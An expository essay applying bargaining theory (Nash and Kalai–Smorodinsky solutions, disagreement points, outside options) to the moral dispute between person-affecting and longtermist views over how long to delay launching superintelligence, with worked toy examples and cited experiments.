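# The choice of disagreement point in bargaining over the pace of AI development

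## Two moral views of how fast AI should be developed, and the idea of a bargain between them

Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that would far outperform humans at nearly every intellectual task. People who think it is possible disagree about how soon anyone should build it. Much of the disagreement is about facts, such as how likely such a system would be to kill everyone and how fast research could reduce that risk. But some of it is moral and would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts, because people differ over whose lives count. Bargaining theory, the branch of game theory about how parties with partly opposed interests can reach a deal, gives a way to calculate a compromise between the moral positions. The calculation depends on what happens if there is no deal, which neither position specifies.

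On a *person-affecting view*, outcomes matter through their effects on particular people, which in this dispute mostly means people now alive. On a *longtermist view*, all future generations carry great weight, including people who may never exist. The pace of development can be simplified to a single number, the *delay*, which is the number of years between the earliest date on which someone could launch superintelligence and the date on which someone does. This simplification makes the trade-off between launching early and launching late easier to see, though there may be no single launch day, only a long series of incremental advances and deployments, as Bostrom (2026) concedes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

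### What a year of delay costs

By Bostrom's figure, about 170,000 people die every day, or some 62 million a year. Superintelligence would not save all of them. But if it led to cures for most diseases and for ageing, so that everyone had the death rate of a healthy twenty-year-old, life expectancy would be around 1,400 years. A person who died the year before it was launched would then have missed centuries of life. Bostrom compares this to the situation of a heart patient considering bypass surgery. The operation may kill her, but so may the untreated disease, and the chance that it will grows each month she waits.

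Caring only about existing people does not lead to this conclusion unless some of them might live long enough to enjoy what advanced technology brings, as Bostrom (2003) had already pointed out in *Astronomical Waste*. If none of them will, extinction would take about forty years of life from each living person on average. That would be a disaster of roughly the same order as world poverty or disease, and there would be no special reason to hurry. If some might, a person-affecting utilitarian has to weigh the risk that they die of old age against the risk that they die in a catastrophe, and speed becomes valuable. Effective anti-ageing medicine that arrived without superintelligence would greatly reduce the harm of waiting, and Bostrom thinks a delay of fifty years might then make sense even for people now living.

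The longtermist half of *Astronomical Waste* begins with an argument for haste. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains roughly 10^13 stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling them would forgo more than 10^13 possible lives. (With simulated minds running on computers powered by the stars, the figure is about 10^29.) But galaxies last for billions of years, so any realistic delay would waste only a tiny fraction of the total, while extinction would waste all of it. Bostrom concludes that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. Existential risk here includes both extinction and any event that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential.

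Suppose the usable future lasts a billion years and yields value at a steady rate. A delay of *t* years forfeits *t*/1,000,000,000 of that value, and one more percentage point of survival probability is worth 1/100 of it. The two are equal when *t* is ten million. The true break-even delay is a bit longer, because delay forfeits nothing in the cases where humanity dies out anyway.

This is an exchange rate between time and risk, and it does not show that waiting lowers the risk. It also does not automatically apply to AI. An asteroid that sterilised the planet would clearly destroy the long future. Someone who expected the AI systems that displaced humanity to build a worthwhile civilisation of their own would consider the loss much smaller, and would have less reason to accept a long delay. Most longtermists who worry about AI do not expect that.

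### Where the two views agree

The two views need not favour the extremes of launching immediately and never launching. Suppose, for illustration, that an immediate launch would carry a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, that safety research removes a tenth of the remaining launch risk each year, and that other hazards carry a 0.1 percent annual chance of extinction until a successful launch ends them. A longtermist who maximizes humanity's chance of survival should then wait about 38 years, when the launch risk will have fallen just below 1 percent. After that, another year of waiting adds more danger than it removes. For people now alive, the formula in Bostrom's timing model gives a best delay of about nine years, when the launch risk would still be near 19 percent.

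On these assumptions, both views rank any delay shorter than nine years as worse than nine, and any delay longer than 38 years as worse than 38, so they disagree only about the range between. If we start instead from a launch risk of 1 percent, they barely disagree, since the best choice is to launch at once on the person-affecting view and to wait about seven months on the longtermist view.

Agreement that superintelligence should eventually be built is also wider than the public debate suggests. In Bostrom's model, never launching it is the best choice only if the initial risk is extremely high and safety work achieves almost nothing. From a longtermist view, a civilisation that renounces superintelligence still faces other dangers, and even a small annual chance of extinction adds up to near certainty over a long enough time. To Bostrom, even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book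 *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for an indefinite global ban, seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long wait.

### The vocabulary of a bargain

In an example unrelated to AI, an aunt leaves £100 to Ana and Ben on condition that they agree by Friday how to divide it. If they fail, her solicitor will give Ana £30 and the rest to charity.

*Utility* is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a party or according to a moral view. Theorists assign these numbers based on choices among gambles. If Ana is indifferent between £40 for certain and a coin toss between nothing and £100, then her utility for £40 is halfway between her utilities for nothing and £100. The zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, so a utility of 7 for Ana and 5 for Ben does not mean that Ana is better off. For simplicity, the example uses pounds as utility for both.

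The *feasible set* contains every pair of utilities that Ana and Ben could bring about, including wasteful ones, such as £50 for her, £20 for him and £30 wasted. The *Pareto frontier* is the part of that set where neither can gain unless the other loses. Here it consists of the divisions that use up the whole £100. The *fallback* is what happens if they reach no agreement, in this case the solicitor's instructions. The *disagreement point* is the pair of utilities that the fallback yields, here £30 and nothing.

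Ana has no reason to accept less than £30, which rules out part of the frontier. A split of £50 each also looks less even now, because Ana gains £20 by agreeing and Ben gains £50. If the aunt had told the solicitor to give the £30 to Ben instead, they would have had reason to divide the same money differently.

For AI, the feasible set consists of the pairs of utilities that the two moral views assign to each available delay and to lotteries over delays. In the toy calculation above, an immediate launch is feasible but far from the frontier, because waiting nine years is better on both views. The fallback is harder to identify because nobody has specified what happens if the two sides fail to agree.

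### Bargains between theories and bargains between people

It is also less clear who is bargaining than it was with Ana and Ben. The parties may be moral theories, bargaining within a single undecided person who finds both views plausible. She gives each a *credence*, the probability that she assigns to its being correct. She could multiply the stakes on each view by her credence in it and choose the option with the highest total, but this requires a common unit for the stakes. If she counts lives, there are up to 10^23 possible people in the Virgo Supercluster on one side and about eight billion living people on the other, so even a minute credence in longtermism determines her choice, a problem philosophers call fanaticism. If she were allocating money, she could divide it between the views, and Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant observe in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* that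 philanthropists already distribute billions roughly in proportion to credence, but she cannot divide a launch date that way.

The *moral parliament* is an attempt to do better. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, credit the idea to Bostrom in 2006 and set it out formally. Each theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to the person's credence in it. The delegates negotiate and then vote, believing that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes. This gives even a large majority a reason to make concessions, since any vote for an option it dreads might make that option win. In fact the option with the most votes wins, but the delegates do not know this.

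Newberry and Ord give the example of a diner, Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40 percent credence that only human welfare matters, 30 percent that pigs count and clams do not, 10 percent that all animals count, and 20 percent that eating pork is absolutely prohibited. If she follows her favourite theory, she eats the pie. If she picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she has the clams. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would probably settle on the curry, which few delegates rank first but none strongly opposes.

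Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, leave out the voting and apply standard bargaining theory, with moral theories as the players. This makes the idea precise enough to calculate with and removes the need for a common unit of value. However, they tentatively judge the approach inferior to at least one version of averaging, which first rescales each theory's scores to a similar spread.

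They also find that the result depends on how many decisions the theories bargain over at once. In one of their cases, a woman named Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give a million dollars to homeless people or to work against extinction. She gives equal credence to a total utilitarian theory, on which the donation matters far more, and common-sense morality, on which the killing matters far more. If she treats the decisions separately, the bargaining solution is a coin toss for each. If she treats them together, each theory determines the choice that matters more to it, and both do much better. A bargain over delay alone is similarly narrow, because it leaves out trades over other things, such as money for safety research, that might suit both views better than any date.

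The other possibility is that the parties are real people, such as developers, governments, or sections of the public, whose views do not divide neatly between the two theories. Even among people who care only about their own prospects, Bostrom notes, the old and the sick should generally prefer an earlier launch than the young and comfortable. Many people also care about more than their own prospects. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!* (2026), criticizes Bostrom's calculation partly because it counts only people alive today, while he is one of those people and cares about future generations. Bostrom does not present the person-affecting stance as his considered view, and in the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he suggests that it might be one "caucus" in a moral parliament. In a preface to the forum version, he writes that the matching analysis from the longtermist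 side "might never get done".

Several arguments about the right fallback depend on whether the bargain is between groups of people or between moral theories. When groups of people negotiate, there is a fact about what would happen if the talks failed, even if nobody knows it yet. This gives some support to using the world's current trajectory as the fallback. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that theories bargain only in a metaphorical sense, and that there is no obvious fact about what would happen if they didn't agree. Whoever builds the model therefore has to choose a fallback and justify it.

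Bargaining between moral theories also differs from bargaining between groups in how the parties are weighted. A person can weight the theories she is unsure about by her credence in each, and use the same credences as the odds in any fallback that draws lots between them. Groups would have to argue about whether to weight by population, money or military power. Consent also matters only when the parties are people. Haggstrom thinks that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches superintelligence, and a compromise inside one philosopher's head, however well balanced, does not meet that demand.

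Threats are also possible in a bargain between people, but not in one between moral theories, which cannot act. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), Nash described two individuals with "the opportunity to collaborate for mutual benefit in more than one way", and considered only the simpler case in which neither can affect the other without the other's consent. Ana and Ben fit that description. But a developer that launches superintelligence affects everybody, whether they consented or not, and a government that dislikes the terms on offer can speed up its own programme to get better ones.

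## What a disagreement point is, and what it is often confused with

Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, defines a bargaining problem as a pair (*S*, *d*), where *S* is the feasible set and *d* is the disagreement point. In Ana and Ben's case, *d* was £30 for Ana and nothing for Ben. Any other outcome in *S* requires every party's consent, so any one of them can bring about *d* by refusing every offer. Theorists usually assume that some feasible outcome is better than *d* for everyone, since otherwise there would be nothing to negotiate about.

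The disagreement point can differ from the situation when talks begin. In Kıbrıs's main example, the European Union and a candidate country negotiate the tariff that the country will charge on imports from the Union while it prepares to join. If they fail, the tariff stays the same but the accession process ends, so the country loses the prospect of joining that it had when talks began. The situation would also change if talks about AI failed, because the laboratories would continue developing it.

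### A floor and a zero

The disagreement point serves two purposes. It rules out any deal that leaves a party worse off than no deal. It is also the zero from which the theory measures each party's gain, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that a party with little to gain from agreement is in a stronger bargaining position.

An equal split of £50 each would still give Ana more than her £30 fallback. But if gains are measured from that fallback, there is £70 to share. The Nash solution, which maximizes the product of the two gains, gives each of them £35 of that, so Ana ends up with £65 and Ben with £35. Ana's fallback therefore gets her £15 more than an equal split would, even though nobody had proposed to give her less than £30.

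Only the utilities enter the calculation. Two negotiations with the same *S* and the same *d* have the same solution, however different they are in other ways. Theorists call this property welfarism, and Kıbrıs notes that it has drawn criticism. The solution is the same whether Ana's £30 comes from a legal right, from luck or from a threat against Ben. Anyone who thinks the origin of a fallback matters has to take it into account when choosing *d*, because the formula cannot correct for it later.

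### Walking out, breaking down and talking forever

*Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) distinguishes three ways that parties can fail to agree. A party may walk out and take the best alternative available elsewhere, an outside event may end the talks for good, or the talks may never end. Each leads to different payoffs, and a modeller has to decide which of them belong in the disagreement point.

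One way to find out is to model the talks themselves. Suppose Ana and Ben have no deadline and no solicitor. They take turns making offers, and the £100 shrinks by a tenth after every refusal. Let *x* be the share of the pot that the proposer can keep. If Ben refuses Ana's offer, he becomes the proposer and keeps a share *x* of a pot that is 90 percent as large, so Ana must offer him 0.9*x* and has no reason to offer more. That leaves her with 1 − 0.9*x*. Since she is the proposer, this must equal *x*, so *x* is 1/1.9, or about 53 percent. If the pot shrinks less after each refusal, the advantage of going first is smaller, and the split approaches £50 each. This is the Nash solution when the disagreement point is zero for both, the amount each would get if they argued forever.

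Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, compared bargaining where people settle because they are impatient with bargaining where they settle because the talks might break down. In both, the outcome approaches a Nash solution as the pressure to settle becomes negligible. The proper disagreement point is the payoff during deadlock in the first case and the payoff after the breakdown in the second.

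When both pressures are present, a party's disagreement point lies between its deadlock payoff and its breakdown payoff. With the deadlock payoff set at zero, the formula in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* makes the party's disagreement utility λ*b*/(λ + ρ), where *b* is its payoff after a breakdown, λ is the yearly rate at which breakdowns occur, and ρ is the yearly rate at which the party discounts the future. If *b* is 30 and ρ is 5 percent, the disagreement utility is 20 when the breakdown rate is 10 percent a year and 5 when it is 1 percent.

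A launch by somebody during talks about the pace of AI could end the negotiations for good. λ is then the yearly chance of such a launch, and the deadlock payoff depends on what happens in the meantime. The longtermist side could be quite content with deadlock if governments had agreed to halt large training runs during the talks, but not if development continued at full speed. Both situations could be described as "no agreement", but they would support very different deals.

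### Why an outside option often changes nothing

Suppose now that a cousin offers Ana £30 to give up her claim, in which case Ben gets nothing. Ana can expect about £50 if she keeps bargaining, so she would lose £20 by accepting the offer. Ben can ignore any threat to walk out, and the deal stays at £50 each. If the cousin offers £60, Ben has to match it but doesn't have to add anything, so they settle on £60 for Ana and £40 for Ben. An outside option therefore sets a minimum for Ana's share, but it is not the point from which the gains from agreement are measured. A modeller who treated the cousin's offers as disagreement payoffs would predict that Ana gets £65 when the offer is £30 and £80 when it is £60.

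Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, tested these two ways of predicting a deal. Pairs of subjects made alternating offers over £7, and the pot shrank by a tenth with each refusal. The second player could also leave and collect a payment of nothing, £2 or £4, depending on the version of the game. If the payment is a disagreement payoff, an equal division of the gains gives her £3.50, £4.50 or £5.50. If it is an outside option, the calculation above gives her about £3.30 whether the payment is nothing or £2, and £4 when it is £4. The outside-option prediction performed well compared with the equal-division prediction.

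But the result depends on the details of the procedure. In the standard model, a player can leave only after hearing and refusing an offer, so the other side always has a last chance to keep her from leaving. Binmore and colleagues report that if players can instead leave when their own offer is refused, as someone on the telephone can hang up, there are several equilibria, and the threat to leave is credible in only some of them. They also call it "worrying" that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten reached very different conclusions with a model that is not strictly comparable.

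A government negotiating a global AI treaty might be able to sign a smaller agreement with its allies instead. In the standard model, this outside option improves the government's terms in the treaty only if the smaller agreement is better for it than the treaty would otherwise have been. Racing is harder to classify because its role depends on when it would happen. If developers race during the talks, racing is part of the disagreement point and affects every term of the deal. If they would race only after walking out, it is an outside option and may not affect the deal at all.

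### What would happen, and what each side may fairly claim

All of this concerns what rational bargainers will do. Binmore and colleagues say their theory is only peripherally relevant to what a just agreement would be or how a reasonable arbiter would settle a dispute. Kıbrıs similarly distinguishes between using a bargaining rule to describe the outcome of real negotiations and using it to recommend one, as an arbitrator would. An arbitrator might think that Ana's £30 from her cousin deserves some weight even though Ben could safely ignore it.

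The disagreement point can be read predictively, as what would happen without a deal, or normatively, as what each side may fairly claim as its starting point.

Suppose talks on an AI treaty collapse, development continues under existing law, and AI is launched after a delay of three years. With the toy figures used earlier, the launch would carry a risk of about 36 percent of killing everyone. On the predictive reading, the disagreement point is the pair of utilities that launch has on the two views. A delay of nine years would be better on both views. Beyond that, every extra year is worse on the person-affecting view, and by Bostrom's formula a delay of about 19 years is as bad for people now alive as a delay of three. The floor therefore excludes anything longer, including the 38 years that would be best on the longtermist view, because existing law happens to allow an early launch.

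On the normative reading, why should the law's permissiveness give anyone a claim? If nobody may expose the whole world to such a risk without its consent, the fair starting point is no launch. That floor would no longer exclude a launch after 38 years, because people now alive would gain from it compared with no launch ever. But a person with a fatal illness could say that nobody may stop others from developing her cure, which would make the fair starting point a launch as soon as someone can carry one out. The normative reading therefore produces rival starting points even though everyone in this case agrees about the facts.

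The predictive reading also has difficulties. "Existing law" describes the situation just after the talks collapse, but a prediction has to cover the whole period up to the launch. In that time, legislatures might respond to the collapse with new laws, and developers might speed up. Parties who foresee this can also choose how they would act without a deal in order to improve their bargaining position, which turns the disagreement point into a threat point.

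The predictive reading of the floor is hard to avoid when the parties are real, since a government will not willingly sign a treaty that it expects to be worse for it than no treaty. It is much less obvious that the predicted outcome should also be the zero from which gains are measured. If the aim is a fair compromise, using it that way rewards whichever side the law happened to favour when the talks failed.

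### When the parties are moral theories

The predictive reading applies only where there are talks that can fail. Moral theories do not actually negotiate, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that there is any fact to predict. A person torn between two moral theories will presumably do something in the end, but what she does may depend on habit or on who spoke to her last, and it is not clear why that should be the starting point for a bargain between the theories.

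One of their suggestions is to use doing nothing as the disagreement point. What follows from doing nothing depends on who the person is. For a bystander, it means that development continues as before, while for the head of a laboratory it could mean that work stops. Other suggestions include a lottery between the theories' favourite options and a point that combines each theory's worst outcome. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) instead gives each theory's representative a share of the person's resources in proportion to her credence in that theory. Without a deal, each representative can spend its own share, so the fallback is defined at least for money. Bargaining theory can also work without a fallback given in advance. *Collective choice with endogenous reference outcome* (Vartiainen, 2007) derives a solution and a reference point together from a single set of axioms.

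The best reply to the difficulty is that we can stipulate a disagreement point without needing a fact to determine it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say that the task is to choose a point with which bargaining theory gives satisfactory advice, so we can judge a point by the advice that results. In one of their examples, Abdullah awards grants and has four applications. He is unsure whether all sentient creatures count morally or only humans do, and the two theories score the applications as follows:

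| Application | All sentient creatures count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Local eradication of a disease | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

The rat study scores below cash transfers and eradication on both theories, so its inclusion should not affect Abdullah's choice. Suppose he gives the theories equal credence and sets the disagreement point at each theory's lowest score. Adding the rat study then moves the point from (10, 0) to (−50, 0), and the Nash solution switches from funding disease eradication to funding cash transfers. That is a good reason to reject this way of setting the point, whatever one thinks would happen if the theories failed to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prefer to take the lowest scores from the Pareto frontier alone, which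 the rat study cannot affect.

A badly chosen disagreement point can also give the whole decision to a theory that the person almost certainly rejects. Suppose she has 99 percent credence in one theory and 1 percent in another, and each favours a different one of two options. According to the 1 percent theory, the disagreement point is exactly as bad as the worse option. According to the 99 percent theory, it is worse than the worse option by more than 99 times the difference in value between the two options. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's formula then selects the 1 percent theory's favourite option outright. They think it unclear whether real cases meet this condition, and whether such a result is always a mistake, since a theory that is probably false might still describe enormous stakes.

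To judge a disagreement point by its verdicts, we need some verdicts to start from. People on both sides of the dispute about pace could agree that an option like the rat study should make no difference. But this test does not help us choose between racing, the current trajectory and a pause, because each of them can be fixed in advance without regard to which inferior options are available. We would have to compare the delays they produce. Someone who rejects a fallback because it leads to a delay of thirty years already has an opinion about whether thirty years is too long, and the bargain was supposed to help settle that.

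## How the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions respond when the disagreement point moves

A bargaining solution is a rule that selects one outcome from a feasible set, given a disagreement point. The two best known are the Nash solution and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky published in 1975. Moving the disagreement point can change the outcome under one of them but not the other.

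### The Nash solution

For two parties with utilities *u*₁ and *u*₂ and fallback utilities *d*₁ and *d*₂, the Nash solution is the outcome that maximizes

(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)

among the feasible outcomes that are at least as good as the fallback for both. Nash did not begin with this product. He began with four conditions, or axioms, and proved that no other rule satisfies all of them:

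- The outcome is on the Pareto frontier.
- If the problem looks the same from both sides, the parties get equal utilities.
- Changing the zero or the unit of a party's utility scale makes no difference to the outcome.
- If some options disappear but the chosen one is still available, it remains the choice. Theorists call this *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.

Kıbrıs gives a short proof for two parties. By the third axiom, we can rescale the utilities so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the outcome with the largest product is (1, 1). The feasible set then lies on or below the line *u*₁ + *u*₂ = 2, which touches it at (1, 1). Now suppose every point on or below the line were available too. This larger problem is symmetric, so by the first two axioms the parties get (1, 1). By the fourth axiom, removing the added options doesn't change the outcome, so (1, 1) is also the solution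 to the original problem.

If the parties have bargaining weights *p*₁ and *p*₂ that add up to 1, the rule maximizes (*u*₁ − *d*₁)^*p*₁ × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)^*p*₂ instead. This version satisfies all the axioms except symmetry. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use it with credences as the weights. One advantage is that the result doesn't depend on how finely a person divides up the theories she believes in. If she splits a theory with 40 percent credence into two identical copies with 20 percent each, their exponents still add up to 0.4.

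### The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution

The fourth axiom has been controversial since the 1950s. If the options that disappear all favoured Ben, it seems reasonable to adjust the outcome against him. Thomson (2022) notes in *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining* that Nash himself later expressed misgivings about the axiom. Oddly, the axiom can also leave one party worse off when the feasible set grows. In an example from Kapeller and Steinerberger's *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem* (2017), new options move the Nash solution from 0.7 for each party to 0.8 for one and 0.65 for the other.

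Kalai and Smorodinsky kept the other three axioms and replaced the fourth with *individual monotonicity*. Suppose that, for every utility Ana might get, the most that Ben could get is at least as high as it was before. Then Ben must not end up with less. Only one rule for two parties satisfies this together with the other three axioms. It selects the point on the frontier where

(*u*₁ − *d*₁) / (ideal₁ − *d*₁) = (*u*₂ − *d*₂) / (ideal₂ − *d*₂).

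Here ideal₁ is the best utility the first party could get while the second still does at least as well as at the disagreement point, and ideal₂ is the same for the second party. A change of fallback therefore enters the calculation twice. It moves the point from which the rule measures gains, and it also changes the largest gain that the other party could hope for. (Thomson distinguishes this from the Kalai–Rosenthal solution, which uses each party's best utility in the whole feasible set, whatever the fallback.)

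To see the difference, suppose the aunt's will doubles whatever Ana takes from the £100, up to a total of £100 for her. If Ana takes £50, she ends up with £100 and Ben with £50. If they fail to agree, the solicitor gives Ana £20 and Ben £10. The numbers come from another example in Kapeller and Steinerberger, multiplied by a hundred. The first row below gives their results, and the other two give the results when one fallback payment rises by £20.

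| Fallback (Ana, Ben) | Nash solution | Kalai–Smorodinsky solution |
|---|---|---|
| £20, £10 | £100, £50 | £73, £63 |
| £40, £10 | £100, £50 | £82, £59 |
| £20, £30 | £80, £60 | £68, £66 |

Under the Nash solution, Ana already has the most she can get, so a better fallback does not increase her payoff. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, she gains about £9. Somewhat more than half of that comes from her higher starting point. The rest comes from Ben's ideal, which falls from £90 to £80 because any deal must now leave Ana with at least £40. When Ben's fallback improves, the Nash solution moves more, so neither rule is always more sensitive.

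Kapeller and Steinerberger think the Nash result in the first row could seem unfair to Ben, since Ana gets everything she can use. One could also argue that giving Ana less would be unfair to her, because each extra pound for her costs Ben only 50p.

### When the frontier is a straight line

The two solutions coincide in the simplest case, where the frontier is a straight line. This happens when only two options are worth considering, such as two launch dates, along with lotteries between them. If we set each party's utility at 1 for its preferred option and 0 for the other, every outcome on the frontier satisfies *u*₁ + *u*₂ = 1.

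The parties have 1 − *d*₁ − *d*₂ to share beyond their fallbacks. The product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal, so the Nash solution gives each party half. For the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the first party's ideal is 1 − *d*₂ and the second's is 1 − *d*₁. The largest possible gain is then the same for both, and equal fractions of it are equal amounts. Either way,

*u*₁ = (1 + *d*₁ − *d*₂) / 2.

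With Ana's original fallback of £30 and nothing for Ben, this gives her £65, as before. She would also get £65 if the fallbacks were £50 and £20, because her share depends only on the difference between them. Each extra pound in her fallback raises her share by 50p, and each extra pound in Ben's lowers it by 50p.

With unequal weights, the weighted Nash solution is

*u*₁ = *d*₁ + *p*₁(1 − *d*₁ − *d*₂).

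Each party gets its fallback plus a share of the remainder equal to its weight. The levels of the fallbacks now matter, not only the difference between them. If the first party has a weight of 0.1 and both fallbacks are 0, it gets 0.1. If both fallbacks are 0.3, it gets 0.34. High fallbacks for both sides protect the weaker party because less is left to share according to weight.

The formula also implies that a party gains more from a better fallback when its weight is low. A party with weight *p*₁ keeps a fraction 1 − *p*₁ of any improvement in its fallback, which is 90 percent at a weight of 0.1 and 10 percent at 0.9. For a moral view in which someone has little credence, the choice of fallback can therefore matter far more than a modest change in that credence.

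Most real problems have more than two options, so the frontier can bend. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, each of two theories gives its own favourite option a score of 1 and the other's favourite 0, but both give a third option 0.7. If the disagreement point is (0, 0), the Nash solution selects the third option for any credences between 30 and 70 percent. With equal credences, it still does so if the first theory's fallback rises from 0 to as much as 0.4. A rise to 0.4 moves the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome from (0.7, 0.7) to about (0.78, 0.52). A good compromise option can therefore make the Nash solution insensitive to quite large disagreements about the fallback, but it doesn't do this for the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

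### Better fallbacks, and fallbacks that make no difference

Early work on bargaining concentrated on changes in the feasible set. By the time Bossert and Peters wrote *Efficient Solutions to Bargaining Problems with Uncertain Disagreement Points* (1999), a substantial literature also covered changes in the disagreement point, including cases where the parties are unsure what it is.

*Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point* (Thomson, 1987) shows that if one party's fallback utility rises while everything else stays the same, the best-known solutions never give that party less. With equal weights and a smooth frontier, the Nash solution is the point where a small move along the frontier reduces one party's gain over its fallback by the same percentage as it raises the other's. When one party's fallback improves, its gain at that point shrinks, so the same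 move now changes its gain by a larger percentage, and the solution shifts in its favour.

When two parties bargain along a frontier, any gain for Ana is a loss for Ben. With three or more parties, Thomson found that an improvement in Ana's fallback can also benefit others. Suppose Ana and Carol both want one option, Ben wants the other, and all three fallbacks are 0. The Nash solution is a lottery with a two-thirds chance of the option Ana and Carol want. If Ana's fallback rises to 0.3, that chance rises to about 73 percent, so Carol benefits even though her own fallback has not changed. *On the sensitivity matrix of the Nash bargaining solution* (2007) derives the condition under which this cannot happen for small changes.

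The result also assumes that every party has to consent. *Legislative bargaining with heterogeneous disagreement values* (Miller, Montero and Vanberg, 2018) models talks that may break down after any failed round. A player with a better fallback gets more when a deal needs unanimity, but under majority rules a better fallback can reduce a player's expected payoff. A plausible reason is that someone who needs only some of the votes will seek them from the players who would accept the least, and a player who can do well without a deal will demand more. A country with a good fallback might have the same problem when negotiating an AI treaty that could go ahead without that country.

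The Nash solution does not change when the disagreement point moves in a straight line towards it, as Peters and van Damme (1991) showed in *Characterizing the Nash and Raiffa Bargaining Solutions by Disagreement Point Axioms*. They used this property to characterize the Nash solution without the controversial fourth axiom. For example, if Ana and Ben's fallback moved halfway to their deal, to £47.50 for Ana and £17.50 for Ben, they would still reach the same deal.

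Two parties can therefore disagree about the fallback and still agree about the deal. Suppose two governments bargain over a straight-line frontier with equal weights, and one thinks the collapse of talks would be much worse than the other does. They will calculate the same outcome if the more pessimistic government's estimates are lower by the same amount for both governments, in the scaled utilities, but not if they disagree about which of them the collapse would hurt more.

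The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution does not have this property in general, because moving the disagreement point also moves the ideal point. In the example with the doubled inheritance, the fallback of £20 and £10 gave Ana about £73. If we move the fallback halfway towards that deal, she gets about £79.

If the fallback is already on the frontier, neither party can gain without a loss to the other, so the fallback is the only outcome acceptable to both. If it is close to the frontier, the choice between the two solutions matters little, because all the deals that both parties would accept are nearly the same. In the earlier toy calculation, any delay between nine and 38 years is on the frontier, unless some lottery over dates is better on both views. If no lottery is better, someone who proposes a launch after twenty years as the fallback is also proposing it as the deal.

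### How real bargainers respond

To find out whether people bargain in this way, researchers have to vary the disagreement point. Chambers and Echenique (2014), in *On the consistency of data with bargaining theories*, studied what an observer who doesn't know people's utility functions could learn from the sums they agree on. If the disagreement point is always the same and symmetric, the observer cannot distinguish the Nash solution from a rule that maximizes total utility or one that maximizes the utility of the worse-off party. All three fit the data provided that the two parties' payments rise and fall together.

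Anbarci and Feltovich (2013), in *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, had subjects divide a sum of money with changing opponents and gave each subject a randomly drawn fallback worth between 5 and 45 percent of that sum. Theory predicts that an extra pound in a player's own fallback raises her payoff by 50p and an extra pound in her opponent's lowers it by 50p. The subjects responded about half as much. A simple model in which people also care about the other player's payoff explains the shortfall, but risk aversion does not.

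The random draw might have been part of the reason, since people may be reluctant to exploit an advantage they got by luck. In *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) therefore had 176 subjects earn their fallbacks by encoding strings of letters as numbers, at 15p a string. Pairs then bargained over £10. In one version, each person named a single demand, and both received only their fallbacks if the demands added up to more than £10. In the other, they had two minutes to exchange offers.

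The table adds together the effects of a player's own fallback and her opponent's. The predicted total is 1.

| | Single demands | Free exchange of offers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither fallback above £5 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| One fallback above £5 | 0.70 | 0.82 |

Earning the fallback does not seem to have made much difference, though the experiment had no group with unearned fallbacks for comparison. It did matter whether an equal split was acceptable to both players. When neither had a fallback above £5, about half the agreements were equal splits. When one did, a £5 share would have paid her less than her fallback, and equal splits almost disappeared. With free bargaining, the response in those cases was statistically indistinguishable from the prediction.

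The straight-line formula therefore probably exaggerates how much moderate differences in fallback affect real negotiations when an equal split is available. It is hard to say what would count as an equal split in a dispute over the pace of AI. The midpoint between two proposed launch dates might attract negotiators in the same way, but the subjects in these experiments bargained only over money. An arbitrator who thinks fallbacks should count in full can still say that the subjects were too generous.

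### When a very bad fallback favours an unlikely theory

The straight-line formula also explains the troubling result from the previous section, that a theory can determine a person's choice even when she has very little credence in it.

Suppose there are two options, and let theory 1 be the one she probably accepts. The worse option has a utility of 0 on each theory, but the disagreement point can be worse than both options, so *d*₁ may be negative. If she has 90 percent credence in theory 1, and the disagreement point is (−10, 0), the weighted Nash formula gives

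*u*₁ = −10 + 0.9 × 11 = −0.1.

No available option scores below 0 on theory 1. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that the Nash solution is then the nearest available point, which is theory 2's favourite option. Setting *u*₁ below 0 and rearranging gives their general condition, here in the scaled utilities:

*p*₂ / *p*₁ > (1 − *d*₂) / (−*d*₁).

The table shows how far below the worse option the disagreement point has to be on theory 1 if on theory 2 it is exactly as bad as the worse option. The unit is the difference between the two options on theory 1.

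| Credence in theory 2 | Distance at which theory 2's favourite has an even chance | Distance beyond which it wins outright |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49 | 99 |
| 10% | 4 | 9 |
| 20% | 1.5 | 4 |
| 30% | 0.7 | 2.3 |

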